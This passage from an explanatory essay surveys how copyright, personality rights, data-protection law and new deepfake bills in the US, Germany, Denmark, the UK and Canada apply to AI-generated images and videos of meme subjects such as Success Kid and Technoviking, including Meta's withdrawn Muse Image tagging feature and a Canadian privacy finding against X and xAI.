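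The Eighth Circuit has not decided whether a photographer who encourages memes gives strangers permission to make them. Someone who followed Griner's instructions would have a much better argument than King's committee did. But those instructions were for making a meme, which usually means adding a caption. They are weak evidence that she would allow a generated video of her son.

### Why the mother won and the son lost

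Sam's claim concerned the use of his likeness, not ownership of the photo. Iowa law lets a person sue others who use his or her name or likeness for their own benefit, typically in advertising. The Griners argued that the post falsely implied that Sam endorsed King. The defence said federal copyright law overrode this claim, but Williams disagreed because the post was commercial, and he let the claim go to trial.

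The jury gave no reasons for rejecting Sam's claim. Jurors may have doubted that anyone would take a picture of a baby as a political endorsement. They may also have thought the post used the meme rather than Sam's own reputation, which would make the use of his likeness incidental and so not covered by Iowa law. Only the defendants appealed, so the appeals court did not review that verdict. Goldman thinks the claim "was not lightweight", and a different jury might have accepted it.

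The defence also argued that if anyone was the photo's author, it was Sam, because he made the gesture and his mother only happened to photograph it. Williams held that capturing the moment was creative enough to give her a copyright. He did not need to decide whether Sam was a co-author.

The mother's copyright served both her and Sam here because they objected to the same post, but that won't always happen. King's lawyers wrote that Sam had testified that his mother consulted him about only one use of his image, an endorsement of Bernie Sanders. They gave no reference for this and had an interest in making her look bad. If it is true, we can infer little from her licensing decisions about what Sam would have accepted.

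### Where copyright in a photo stops

King's contractor used Sam's figure exactly as the camera had recorded it. Even so, Williams called it a "very close call" whether the post was similar enough to the photo to infringe, because the post added text, replaced the background, and made Sam smaller and moved him. He left that question to the jury. He also ruled that Griner's copyright covered only this image, not every image of Sam taken at that place and time, so someone else on the beach could have photographed the same raised fist without infringing.

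The distinction between a photo and the face in it matters more with a generator, which can depict the same child without reusing the photo. A generated picture of Sam at a birthday party might show his recognisable face but not the beach, the camera angle or the moment in his mother's photo. For a copyright claim, she would have to show that the new picture copied something original in hers, and his face isn't her creative work.

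In 2026 a German court similarly distinguished a photo from its subject, in a case about an AI-generated picture. Fstoppers' *A German Court Says an AI Comic Made From a Dog Photo* describes a photographer who sells underwater portraits of dogs. A former partner, who ran a dog school, uploaded her photo of a dog reaching for a red toy to AI software. He prompted it to make a new image and published the comic-style result on his website. She applied for a preliminary injunction, a quick court order that can be made before a full trial.

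The first court refused. According to D Young & Co's *AI output and copyright infringement*, the court treated the comic as a free adaptation, which under German law is a new work different enough from the original to need no permission. The Higher Regional Court in Düsseldorf rejected the photographer's appeal on 2 April 2026 (case I-20 W 2/26).

The Decoder's *German court rules AI comic adaptation of copyrighted photo doesn't violate* reports that the court found the comic had not copied the photo's creative choices, such as framing, perspective, lighting and sharpness. Copyright protects those choices, but anyone may depict the subject, a diving dog. The judges followed a recent European Court of Justice ruling, under which courts look for specific creative elements that have been recognisably copied rather than rely on the overall impression.

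heise online's *AI images in copyright law* concluded that the decision gives people more room to imitate photographic subjects with AI. Digital Camera World's *German court rules against photographer whose 'original' image was used* sided with the photographer and called the comic "incredibly similar" to her photo.

### How far the German ruling applies to Success Kid

Under the German approach, anyone would be free to draw a baby clenching his fist on a beach. But an AI-generated, Ghibli-style Success Kid that kept Griner's framing and perspective might still copy protected elements of his photo.

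Because a dog cannot claim a right over its likeness, the court in the dog case did not have to consider the main issue for a meme subject, which is what a recognisable person could demand. The decision was also preliminary, so a full trial could examine the question more thoroughly.

American law may be stricter about adaptations. It gives the copyright owner the exclusive right to make derivative works, which are new works based on the original, such as a drawing made from a photo. Courts in the Eighth Circuit also compare the "total concept and feel" of two works, which is closer to the overall impression that the German judges gave less weight. A comic that is lawful in Düsseldorf could therefore infringe in Iowa. Warhol's portrait of Prince was also a stylised picture made from a photo, and despite its new style, the first fair-use factor did not favour the foundation when it licensed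 the portrait to a magazine.

The table below applies these rulings to Success Kid under US law. The first row describes an actual result, and the others are predictions.

| New picture or video | What it takes from the photo | Griner's copyright claim |
|---|---|---|
| A campaign pastes Sam into a fundraising post | Sam exactly as photographed | Succeeded |
| Someone uploads the photo and animates it for a joke | The whole photo, plus invented movement | Clear copying, but possibly fair use |
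| Someone has the photo redrawn as a cartoon and sells prints | The pose, and perhaps the framing | Uncertain; selling prints weakens a fair-use defence |
| Someone generates Sam at a birthday party | Little beyond a recognisable face | Weak |

Copyright therefore helps least when the generated content is mostly new. In the birthday example, Sam would need a claim of his own, such as the right of publicity, which in many US states lets people control commercial use of their name and likeness. Many other meme subjects, including Arató and the couple in Distracted Boyfriend, could not use copyright in any of these situations unless the photographer agreed to act.

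## Technoviking: the right to refuse, and the newer laws on likeness

Technoviking is the nickname of a man the artist Matthias Fritsch filmed dancing in a Berlin street in 2000. Fritsch made the video, so the dancer had no copyright to enforce, unlike Laney Griner, who later enforced the copyright in her photo of Sam. The dancer relied instead on his personality right, which in Germany lets people control how others use their image and identity. In 2013 a Berlin court banned Fritsch from showing the dancer in recognisable form and ordered him to hand over what the video had earned on YouTube.

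The Technoviking footage was real, whereas more recent rulings and bills deal with faces and voices imitated by software. They differ on whether someone needs permission to post such a picture for fun.

### A dancer at a street parade

Fritsch filmed the four-minute video *Kneecam No. 1* at the Fuckparade, a techno street parade. Morris describes the video in *German court to decide the future of Technoviking*. A stumbling dancer crashes into a woman, and a tall, muscular man with a blond ponytail grabs the dancer by the arms, shoves him away and points at him. Someone hands the tall man a bottle of water, and he dances down the street with others following.

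*Artist Matthais Fritsch sued by reluctant YouTube star* (Pryor, 2013) reports that the clip went online in 2001 and on YouTube in 2006. Few people noticed it until 2007. Fritsch traced its spread from an obscure Central American porn site to humour blogs. It once gained two million views in a night. Fans made remixes, comics and dolls of the dancer.

Retellings also changed the story. In January 2013 Morris wrote that the stumbling man had crashed into the woman. In his June follow-up, *Technoviking prevails in court, still can’t erase Internet fame*, he wrote that Technoviking stopped a drunk man from groping her. Morris gives no source for accusing the man of sexual assault rather than clumsiness.

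Fritsch built part of his career on the video. He lectured about it around the world, collected other people's remixes and made some himself. After it passed four million views, he accepted advertising money from YouTube, which he said paid his rent and health insurance. In 2009 the dancer's lawyers told him to stop using the video and everything derived from it. He immediately stopped taking the money, but the dancer sued about three years later.

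The Technoviking dancer won a judgment without telling the public who he was. He never appeared in court, and Fritsch has declined to name him. Heidi Yeh, by contrast, held a press conference about her claim, which put her name in the news again.

### The 2013 judgment

His lawyers held Fritsch responsible for the whole meme. According to Fritsch, they accused him of inventing the nickname and of producing comics and 3D characters to make Technoviking more marketable. He said other people had made most of these works. If Fritsch lost and then broke the ban, he faced a fine of up to €250,000 and up to six months in jail.

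A judge recommended a settlement in January 2013, but the two sides did not agree on one. The court gave its verdict on 11 June. Morris reports the result as Fritsch described it:

| Demand or issue | Outcome, by Fritsch's account |
|---|---|
| The video and stills from it | Fritsch may not show them publicly if the man is recognisable |
| Money from YouTube | Fritsch must pay over €8,000 |
| The man's first lawyer | Fritsch must pay €1,500 |
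| Compensation for pain and suffering | The court refused the €10,000 claim |
| Court costs | Fritsch pays 56%, the man 44% |
| Comics, drawings and 3D characters | Fritsch's summary does not mention them |
| The finger-pointing pose, which the man's lawyers wanted to protect | Fritsch's summary does not mention it |

Fritsch owed about €15,000, including his share of the costs. Pixelating the man's face would not have satisfied the court, because people could still have identified him. The same reasoning could apply to a generated dancer with a different face but the same build, ponytail and movements.

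The order stopped Fritsch, who had filmed the dancer and earned money from the footage, but it applied to no one else. The dancer would have needed a separate case against each person who had adapted the video. The German law blog iRights commented that the case showed how little the law could do about internet phenomena, since thousands of adaptations would stay online. Fritsch had said before the verdict that trying to remove Technoviking from the web would be "a Don Quixote action".

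The comics, drawings and 3D figures matter most for generative reuse because they were new depictions of the dancer rather than copies of footage. German courts usually divide costs according to how much each side won, so the 44% share means the dancer lost a good part of his case. The refused compensation accounts for some of that. The court may also have rejected demands about the comics and figures only because other people had made them. We therefore can't tell from the cost split whether making a new picture of him would infringe his rights.

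### Consent, art and contemporary history

Germany's rules on pictures of people come from a 1907 law, the Art Copyright Act. Section 22 allows a person's picture to be distributed or publicly displayed only with that person's consent. In doubtful cases, the law presumes consent from someone who accepted payment to be pictured. That presumption could count against a stock model such as András Arató, but not against a stranger dancing at a parade. *Leitfaden Fotorecht*, the DFJV's guide for photographers, likewise presents consent as the rule and then lists the exceptions.

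Section 23 allows publication without consent in four situations:

- The picture belongs to contemporary history, which covers matters of public interest.
- The person is incidental to a landscape or other place.
- The picture shows a gathering or procession in which the person took part.
- Nobody commissioned the portrait, and publishing it serves a higher interest of art.

Even then, publication is unlawful if it harms a legitimate interest of the person shown.

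Fritsch's main objection was that the video was art. His lawyer, Alexandra Hölzer, told Pryor that barring artists from showing videos of people at public exhibitions would substantially limit the freedom of art, which Germany's constitution protects. Fritsch said he supported privacy, but thought taking his YouTube earnings amounted to telling artists they could not profit from their work. He wanted to appeal but feared going further into debt.

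Fritsch had a good point about exhibitions, because much documentary art shows strangers in public and would be very difficult to make under a strict consent rule. It is harder to see why artistic freedom entitled him to keep the advertising money, since he could exhibit the video without it. He also asked who could have expected video memes in 2000, but the dancer could not have expected them either.

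The exception for processions sounds closer to the facts, but much of the video follows one man rather than the parade. It is less clear whether a clip becomes contemporary history by going viral. In one case published in the Bavarian state's legal database, the defendant used the contemporary-history argument to defend showing a video of a woman without pixelation (Gesetze Bayern, 2025). In a separate case in the same database, a court refused an injunction in a dispute about people singing a xenophobic slogan to the dance hit "L'amour toujours" (Gesetze Bayern, 2024). It treated the singing as contemporary history because the slogan was part of a wide public debate about hostility to foreigners, not because of how many people had watched. Technoviking's dance had millions of viewers but nothing to do with a political dispute.

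Other German rulings deal more directly with new depictions. In 1999 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, considered an advertisement that restaged a scene from *The Blue Angel* with a lookalike of Marlene Dietrich. The court treated the advertisement as a picture of Dietrich because people recognised her in it. A generated Technoviking could count as a picture of the real man for the same reason.

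In 2005, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on a satirical montage in which a magazine had put the head of Ron Sommer, who ran Deutsche Telekom, on another man's body. Sommer complained that the magazine had also subtly changed his face. The judges held that personality rights protect people against manipulated pictures that appear to be authentic. Readers could tell that the scene was a joke, but not that someone had altered his features. Most Little Fatty posters would have been safer under this reasoning than a convincing fake photo.

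### An AI voice in Berlin

In LG Berlin II (2 O 202/24, 20 August 2025), a Berlin regional court applied personality rights to an AI imitation of a voice. Manfred Lehmann, the German dubbing voice of Bruce Willis, had sued a YouTuber for using an AI version of his voice as commentary in two videos. The YouTuber, who had 190,000 subscribers and an online shop, argued that buying the AI voice had given him the right to use it, particularly for satire, according to IPKat's *Berlin Regional Court indirectly exclaims ‘Yippee-ki-yay’ to AI-voice cloning* (2025).

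The court disagreed. *Voice Actor v. YouTube Creator*, a case summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, explains that the general right of personality includes a right to one's own voice. The imitation was so similar that a significant part of the public connected it with Lehmann. Neither satire nor the freedoms of art and speech justified its use.

The YouTuber had to pay €4,000 and €1,155.80, plus interest. Härting's *Voice clones by AI in court* describes the award as a licence fee under the law of unjust enrichment, which makes people pay for a benefit they had no right to take. Härting also reports an order to stop using the voice, but the formal orders in LG Berlin II cover only payments and costs. Heise's *Personal rights* called the decision an important signal for AI and personality rights. But it is a first-instance ruling, so other courts do not have to follow it.

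People who use image generators might try the same defence, but the seller of an add-on model of a meme subject cannot pass on rights that the subject never gave. A licence fee would be harder to set than it was for Lehmann, who sells his voice for a living, because Technoviking refused to be marketed and most private people have no usual price for appearing in a picture.

### A picture that earns nothing

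Suppose a fan generates a realistic picture of Technoviking waiting in a supermarket queue and posts it as a joke. The picture is neither sexual nor insulting, and the fan makes no money from it.

In Germany the dancer would have a strong claim, because section 22 applies whether or not anyone makes money. The fan could argue that the picture was art or satire, but it doesn't criticise or mock anyone, and the Sommer ruling counts against a fake that looks authentic. The dancer could probably have it removed, though there would be no earnings for him to claim.

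The dancer would have a weaker claim in most of the United States, because the right of publicity, which comes mainly from state law, usually requires a commercial use. California's main statute covers products, advertising and selling, while New York's covers advertising and the "purposes of trade". The right often protects private people as well as celebrities. In *Fraley v. Facebook* (2011), a federal judge in California let ordinary users pursue a claim over advertisements that showed their friends what they had "liked".

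American courts also give art a good deal of protection. Pryor describes a woman who sued in New York for invasion of privacy after her face appeared in a work by the artist Barbara Kruger. The judge dismissed her claim. Kruger's lawyer said it failed because the photo was "art, not merely commerce".

A new drawing can still infringe if someone sells it. In 2001 the California Supreme Court ruled against an artist who had sold T-shirts with his own realistic drawing of the Three Stooges. The court held that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers works that add significant creative elements to a likeness, but this drawing did little more than reproduce the comedians' faces. A fan who sold the supermarket picture on shirts could face the same problem, but these laws usually wouldn't apply to a fan who posted it for free.

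Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 goes further by making people liable for publishing someone's voice or likeness when they know they aren't authorised to. This part of the law doesn't mention advertising or sales. The Act exempts uses that the First Amendment protects, and these may well include jokes.

The NO FAKES Act, a bill that members of Congress reintroduced in April 2025, would give everyone a federal right over digital replicas of themselves. The bill defines these as highly realistic computer-generated representations of an identifiable person. Someone who posted a replica without permission could be liable even if they earned nothing from it, provided they knew it was unauthorised or deliberately avoided finding out. The definition would exclude a cartoon of Technoviking but could cover the realistic supermarket picture.

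The bill exempts genuine commentary, criticism, satire and parody, among other uses. A fan would probably call the supermarket picture a parody, but a court might ask what it parodied, since it only puts a familiar man in an ordinary place. Explaining why a picture counts as satire or criticism may get harder as the scene gets more harmless.

### Denmark's bill is not yet law

Reports about Denmark conflict because the government announced its plan long before it introduced a bill. In March 2026, Verfassungsblog's *Copyrighting Voice and Image* (2026) gave 31 March as the expected start date for the new right. The *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, which Denmark had sent to the EU for review, gave 1 July 2026. The right took effect on neither date. IBTimes UK's *Why Does Owning Your Own Face Need a Law?* explains that the government had not introduced a bill by the time of the general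 election.

Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reported the bill's introduction on 8 October 2026. RTV Slon's *Danska želi zabraniti AI lažne snimke građana* reported that the bill, L 49, had its first reading on 22 October, then went to committee and was still before parliament. If parliament passes it, the government wants it to take effect on 1 January 2027.

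Denmark's proposed section 73a would ban publicly sharing realistic digital imitations of someone's appearance, voice or movements without that person's consent. It would protect everyone, including foreigners, until 50 years after the year of their death. Danish law already requires consent for commercial use of someone's picture, so the main change for meme subjects is that non-commercial sharing of these imitations would require it too. People could still generate pictures privately.

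Under the text sent to the EU, a picture is "realistic" if viewers could mistake it for a real depiction of the person. Discreet fangs or elf ears might not prevent this, but neon green skin and pink eyes could. SCP-067, with glowing eyes and a huge mouth, would probably fall outside the law, as would the Ghibli-style Disaster Girl. The draft also excludes drawn and painted portraits, even lifelike ones, so most of the Technoviking comics would be allowed. The original video would also be allowed because it isn't a digital imitation.

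The supermarket picture looks real, so it would probably need consent. The fan might avoid needing consent by clearly labelling the picture as AI-generated, because a clear label normally removes the risk of confusion. But people often lose or crop out labels when they repost a picture. The draft's ban applies regardless of intent, so it could also cover someone who reposts an unlabelled copy and believes it is real.

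There is an exception for imitations that are mainly caricature, satire, parody, pastiche or criticism of society or people in power. It doesn't apply to misinformation that could seriously endanger someone's rights or essential interests, including privacy and reputation. People who know the Scumbag Steve meme might take a generated photo of Blake Boston stealing a lighter as a joke, but an employer who doesn't know it might believe he stole one. A court would have to weigh free expression against the risk to Boston, considering how realistic the picture was and what it showed.

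Biometric Update's *Denmark moves to give people legal control over deepfake likenesses* points out that powerful people could test the satire exception to avoid mockery. This danger is greater for jokes about politicians than for the supermarket picture, which has no political message to protect, but the proposed right would belong to both politicians and meme subjects.

Breaking section 73a would not be a crime, but people could claim compensation in the civil courts. IBTimes UK reports that whoever shared the imitation would have to show that the person imitated had consented. The section's main purpose is to give people a clear legal basis for demanding removal, since EU law requires platforms to act against illegal content. Technoviking's 2013 judgment bound only Fritsch. Under the Danish bill, someone in his position would still have to find every realistic imitation, but he could report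 each one to the platform hosting it without first suing the person who made it.

Critics object to putting this right in copyright law. The European Commission questioned whether intellectual property law was suitable and asked Denmark to revise its draft (Preiss, 2026, *EU asks Denmark to revise deepfake draft law*). *Copyright or personality rights?* (Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro, 2026) calls the proposal well-intentioned but fundamentally flawed.

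Part of the concern is that copyright treats rights as tradable. Verfassungsblog notes that personality rights are traditionally defensive and not transferable. The Danish draft would let people transfer, by agreement, the right to use an imitation. This could help someone like Arató, who agreed to a digital twin and might want to license it. It could also harm a young model who signs a broad release without expecting an agency to generate new pictures of her for years. IBTimes UK reports that people could withdraw consent for future publication, but that a contract might limit the effect.

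### Cyprus, France and the United Kingdom

Cyprus passed a similar law first. Its parliament amended the copyright law in March 2026, according to Michael Kyprianou & Co.'s *Can Someone Digitally Copy Your Face And Voice?* (2026). The amendment requires express consent for deepfakes of a person's physical characteristics and has much the same exceptions for parody and satire as the Danish bill.

France takes a narrower approach. Darik News, a Bulgarian outlet relaying Euronews, reports that French law bans sharing AI-generated images or audio of people without their consent unless they are obviously artificial or labeled. A label would make the supermarket picture lawful under this rule.

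UK law gives people no general right to control the use of their image. Celebrities have used the law of passing off, which stops traders from misleading customers about who is behind a product. In 2015 the Court of Appeal in London ruled for the singer Rihanna after Topshop sold a T-shirt with her photo on it, because her fans were likely to think she had authorised the shirt. A private person with no merchandise or public endorsements would find it hard to make that argument, especially about a picture that was shared for free and not used to sell anything.

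The dancer could try other British laws. Defamation requires serious harm to his reputation, which a picture of him in a supermarket queue is unlikely to cause. Misuse of private information requires a reasonable expectation of privacy, and shopping is a weak basis for one. Harassment law might apply if the fan kept sending him such pictures, and data-protection law could also matter, but none of these laws gives him a simple right to refuse. Britain has no likeness right, so there is no parody exception to one. British copyright law does have a parody exception, but it limits the photographer's claims, not the dancer's.

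The government opened a consultation on copyright and AI in December 2024. It asked whether people need more protection from digital replicas, but the consultation itself did not add any.

The table below compares the main laws and bills. The last column assumes that the picture has no label.

| Law or bill | Who is covered | Must the use be commercial? | Parody | The supermarket picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
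| Germany, sections 22 and 23 | Everyone | No | No separate exception; courts weigh artistic freedom | Probably needs consent |
| US right of publicity | Often everyone, but it varies by state | Usually | The First Amendment protects much of it | Usually allowed |
| NO FAKES Act, as reintroduced | Everyone | No | Exempt | May need consent |
| Denmark's bill L 49 | Everyone | No | Exempt unless it is seriously harmful misinformation | Probably needs consent |
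| UK | No general likeness right | Yes, for passing off | No likeness right to limit | Probably allowed |

### Sexual deepfakes

Laws on sexual deepfakes apply whether or not the person shown is in a meme. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish certain intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove reported images within 48 hours, as Lindahl's *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes* explains. In England and Wales, creating or requesting an intimate deepfake without consent became a crime in February 2026, according to Darik News. Under an EU directive, most member states have until 14 June 2027 to criminalise making and publicly sharing sexual deepfakes without consent where this is likely to cause serious harm. Denmark is exempt.

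## Meta's Muse Image: public photos treated as available for generation

In July 2026 Meta released an image generator that let users make pictures of another person by typing that person's Instagram username. Meta included adults with public accounts by default. Actors' representatives and privacy groups objected, and Meta withdrew the feature after three days. The dispute was about whether a company may offer strangers' photos for generation without asking them, which is an earlier step than the one in Technoviking's case, where someone had shared footage of him.

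### Tagging a public account

Meta launched Muse Image, an image generator in its Meta AI chatbot, on 7 July. A user could type "@" and the name of a public Instagram account in a prompt, and Muse Image used photos from that account as reference images. *Meta's Muse Image Faces Backlash Over Instagram Consent* (Ticong, 2026) explains that a prompt could combine several references, for example to put a person from one account into a particular outfit or setting. Many Instagram accounts show their owner's face from dozens of angles, so a generator has less to make up than with a single meme photo.

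Instagram added two switches under "Sharing and reuse" in its settings, one for posts and one for Reels, its short videos. Both were on by default, according to The News International's *Your public Instagram photos are now AI fodder by default*. Meta excluded private accounts and those of users under 18. Some accounts did not have the switches yet, so their owners' surest protection was to make the account private.

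Meta did not tell people when someone used their photos. Android Authority quoted Instagram's support page: "you will not be notified about content created using AI features at Meta." Opting out, or even making the account private, did not remove pictures that others had already generated.

A reporter tested the feature for Digital Camera World's *Instagram’s controversial AI won’t just copy your face*. Meta AI refused to generate an image of the reporter, who had restricted reuse before the launch, even though the reporter was logged in as the account's owner. In this small test, the setting protected someone who had already used it. The third account name the reporter tried belonged to a stranger, and Meta AI generated an image that looked a lot like the real person.

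The exclusion for under-18s depended on the age of the account's owner, and Ticong notes that Meta did not explain what happened to a child shown in an adult's public post. Many child memes begin with such a post. If Laney Griner had put her beach photo of Sam on her own public Instagram account in 2026, the exclusion might not have covered him, because the account belonged to an adult.

### Opt-in or opt-out?

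An opt-out system lets a company use someone's photos until that person objects, while an opt-in system requires the person's agreement first. The systems differ in how they treat people who take no action. With Muse Image, those people included anyone who had not yet heard of the feature, which was only a few days old.

SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, urged its members and all other Instagram users to opt out. It called "anything other than a clear and conspicuous opt-in" unacceptable, Bueno Rebolledo and Dey reported in *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*. Creative Artists Agency (CAA), which represents actors such as Tom Cruise and Zendaya, demanded "clear, documented consent" for any use of a person's likeness. CAA also wanted artists to be able to set terms and monitor how others used their likeness, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image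 maker draws fire over consent*. That would suit performers, who have agents and a market price, but most meme subjects have neither.

Thorin Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told the Washington Examiner that the setting "should absolutely be opt-in" (*Privacy advocates fret over Meta image tool that works on public accounts*, 2026). He called the feature a new use of photos that people had been posting for years. Anyone who made an account public in 2016 had agreed to let strangers look at it, but could hardly have considered an image generator that did not yet exist. The consumer group Public Citizen called the feature an "egregious invasion" of privacy, and the British groups Privacy International and Foxglove also objected.

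Meta replied that it had built in protections against violent, sexual or defamatory pictures of real people. It also said that adults could opt out with "easy-to-use controls" and that users could report content that broke its rules. The protections may have stopped some of the worst pictures, but the critics wanted people to have a say over harmless ones too. Meta also did not notify the people shown, so they might not know there was a picture to report.

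A permission-based version of the feature was feasible. The Decoder's *Meta kills Muse Image feature that let anyone generate AI photos* compares the feature to "cameos" in Sora, OpenAI's discontinued video app. Sora users could create a cameo of themselves and decide whether others could put it in their videos. The Decoder says cameos were a viral hit at launch, although interest soon faded, so asking permission did not stop people from trying them. There are still arguments for an opt-out. People with public accounts have chosen to let strangers see their photos, and a tagging feature is of little use at first if hardly anyone has agreed to take part.

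### What Meta withdrew and what stayed

Alexandr Wang, who heads Meta's AI laboratory, told Axios that the company was considering its next steps. On 10 July, Meta updated *Introducing Muse Image* (2026) to say that the tagging feature "missed the mark" and was no longer available. SAG-AFTRA called the decision "the responsible thing to do."

Some coverage made the withdrawal sound broader than it was. Business Standard's *What was Meta's Muse AI, the feature pulled days after its launch?* opens by reporting that Meta had withdrawn Muse Image itself, but later explains that Meta had ended only the use of public profiles. Arora (2026) reported in *Meta removes controversial AI image feature from Instagram days after launch* that the generator remained available, and that Meta removed the tagging and the setting for AI reuse.

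| Function | Position after 10 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tagging a public Instagram account to generate a picture | Withdrawn |
| The setting that blocked this use | Removed |
| Generating pictures from a text prompt | Stayed |
| Editing a photo or blending several photos | Stayed |
| Searching the web for visual references | No withdrawal announced |
| Pictures that users had already made by tagging | No deletion announced |
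| Meta's use of public posts to train AI models | Unchanged |

The tagging feature used an account's photos as references when someone made a request, which does not require training on them. *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026), by the law firm CMS, described the concerns as being about training an image generator on public content, which is a separate practice. Meta also trains models on public posts. Before the launch, the British consumer organisation Which? explained that Meta could use adults' public photos, captions and posts for training by default, and that users could submit an objection.

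Users could apparently still upload a photo of someone else. Meta's updated announcement continued to offer editing of existing photos, and its *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* (2026) describes combining many reference images, including images of people. Meta does not say in either post whose photos users may upload. Its filters may refuse some requests, but no one seems to have published a test of uploading a stranger's photo after 10 July.

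An older Meta feature made pictures of the user. Its terms, in Meta's *AI Disclosures*, required users to promise that the photos they supplied showed nobody else. Users could easily break this promise, but it made clear that they were not allowed to use other people's faces.

### Public photos under the GDPR

The Decoder says stricter data-protection rules would probably have stopped the tagging feature in Europe, but doesn't explain how. The main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how organisations in the EU handle information about identifiable people. It also covers companies elsewhere that offer services to people in the EU, and the UK has kept a similar law. A recognisable photo is personal data, and the law applies if a company processes it by computer or keeps it in an organised file, with no general exception for public photos.

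A company needs one of six legal bases to use personal data:

- The person has consented.
- The company needs the data to carry out a contract with that person.
- A law requires the company to use it.
- Someone's life or other vital interests depend on it.
- The company is carrying out an official task in the public interest.
- The company or someone else has a legitimate interest that the person's own interests and rights do not override.

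For a feature like tagging, the only realistic legal bases under the GDPR are consent and legitimate interests. A contract is a poor fit because Instagram can show people's posts without letting strangers generate pictures of them. Consent requires a clear affirmative act, and a switch the company has already turned on does not count, so Meta's default would have had to rest on legitimate interests.

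To rely on legitimate interests as a legal basis, a company must have a genuine interest, need the data to pursue it, and weigh that interest against the effect on the person. It must consider what people could reasonably expect, and children's interests count heavily. People can object later. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused, in urgent proceedings, to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public posts, and accepted legitimate interests as a basis. By contrast, the Dutch data-protection authority fined the facial-recognition company Clearview AI €30.5 million in 2024 for building a database from faces on the web.

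Neither decision settles how the law treats a tagging feature. Clearview turned faces into codes for identifying people, which Meta's feature did not need to do. The Cologne case concerned training, which mixes one person's posts with those of millions of others. Tagging singles out one person and produces a new picture of them for a stranger, so the balance of interests is less favorable to Meta than it was in Cologne, especially if Meta doesn't tell the person.

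Companies and users sometimes cite the GDPR's clause on data that a person has "manifestly made public". The clause applies only to especially sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or sexual orientation, whose use the GDPR generally bans. It lifts the ban when people have clearly published such data about themselves, but the company still needs one of the GDPR's six legal bases to use the data. An ordinary portrait does not usually fall under the ban, so the clause often doesn't affect it.

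The person shown must also be the one who published the data. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice required that the person had clearly and deliberately made the data available to the general public. András Arató, who lives in Budapest, put his holiday selfies online and later opened his own Hide the Pain Harold pages, so the clause could apply to anything sensitive in those posts. It could not apply on the same grounds to the video of Technoviking dancing, because Matthias Fritsch filmed and uploaded it.

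The GDPR also exempts people acting for purely personal or household purposes. Someone who generates a picture of Arató at a family party and shows it only to relatives is probably exempt. But in *Lindqvist* (2003), a case about a Swedish church volunteer who had written about her colleagues on a web page, the Court of Justice held that publishing to an unlimited audience is not a household activity. Someone who posts the picture publicly as a joke may instead rely on the exceptions that EU countries make for artistic and other expression. The household exemption does not cover the company that supplies the generator, even when it covers the customer.

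### The Canadian finding on X and xAI

In Canada, X Corp. and xAI tried to place responsibility on the user but failed to persuade the regulator. X Corp. runs the social network X, and xAI develops Grok, a chatbot that makes and edits images. In late December 2025, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those other users had posted. People soon used Grok to make sexualised deepfakes of real women and children.

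The Privacy Commissioner of Canada opened an investigation into X Corp. and X.AI in January 2026 and published the result on 11 June as *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). PIPEDA is Canada's federal privacy law for businesses. The Commissioner found that neither company had valid consent to use people's personal information to generate sexualised deepfakes, and that a reasonable person would consider this use inappropriate.

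The Commissioner held that a generated picture of an identifiable person is that person's personal information, even if the scene never happened. People who post a holiday photo would not expect a stranger to turn it into a sexualised deepfake. The Commissioner added that the people pictured "may not even have posted the images themselves." Because the generated pictures are sensitive and can cause harm, the companies needed express consent.

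The companies answered that users "bear primary responsibility" for what they generate and made the pictures for personal and artistic purposes. The Commissioner disagreed because the companies collected the photos and ran the tool as part of their business. The Commissioner accepted that checking everyone's consent might be impractical on such a large service, but held that this did not reduce the companies' duties. If they could not check consent, they needed safeguards to stop the pictures from being made.

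X Corp. and xAI disputed the findings and said they were taking all reasonable steps. They rejected the Commissioner's recommendation to suspend Grok's image generator but agreed to independent audits and other measures. The Commissioner considered the complaint well-founded and still unresolved, because the companies had not shown that their new safeguards worked.

The investigation covered only sexualised images, so it does not establish that someone needs Sam Griner's consent to generate Success Kid as an astronaut. But the reasoning about personal information and who is responsible would apply equally to that picture. The Commissioner's guidelines also generally call for express consent when a use falls outside people's reasonable expectations, even if the information isn't sensitive. A private person could argue that being put into any invented scene falls outside those expectations,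 but the Commissioner has not decided that here.

### When someone else posted the picture

The people whose photos Meta treated as available for generation in July had at least opened an account, made it public and chosen what to post. They could turn off the switches, delete photos or go private. Many meme subjects never had those choices. Blake Boston's mother posted his picture, schoolmates leaked Ghyslain Raza's tape, and Qian Zhijun did not know at first who had put his photo online.

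Meta's switches gave control to whoever ran an account, not necessarily to the person in its photos. If one of the fake Hide the Pain Harold pages had been a public Instagram account in July 2026, the stranger running it would have decided whether AI could reuse its photos of Arató. Arató could have turned off AI reuse for his own account without affecting that page. An opt-in system would have had the same flaw if it had asked only account holders.

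An opt-out could have kept Muse Image from using the pictures on Zoë Roth's current Instagram account, if the account was public, but it would not have stopped anyone from uploading "Disaster Girl", her childhood photo. A user might not need to upload it, because Meta says Muse Image can search the web for visual references. Meta does not say whether a request for "Disaster Girl" would retrieve that photo.

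Data-protection law covers more cases than an account setting because it gives rights to the person shown, wherever the picture came from. In the EU, Arató could ask Meta to stop using his face even if he had never joined Instagram. If Meta relied on legitimate interests as its legal basis, it would have to show compelling grounds to continue. But Arató would first have to find out about the use, and then make the same request to every other company whose generator accepts his photo.

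## What AI assistants are told to do with requests about meme subjects

Meta's tagging feature raised the question of whose photos an image generator may use. Companies also have to decide what their assistants may make when a user uploads a photo or types the title of a meme. OpenAI has changed its rules on this several times since 2022, when it refused every upload showing a realistic face. Its current usage policies don't mention memes, satire or people known for a single event, but several of the general rules in them apply to meme subjects.

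Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI write their own rules, so a request that ChatGPT should refuse may be acceptable in Claude, Gemini, Meta AI or Grok, or vice versa. X Corp. and xAI placed the main responsibility on users, while OpenAI makes users promise to follow its rules and runs software that tries to catch those who don't.

### From a ban on faces to Sora's characters

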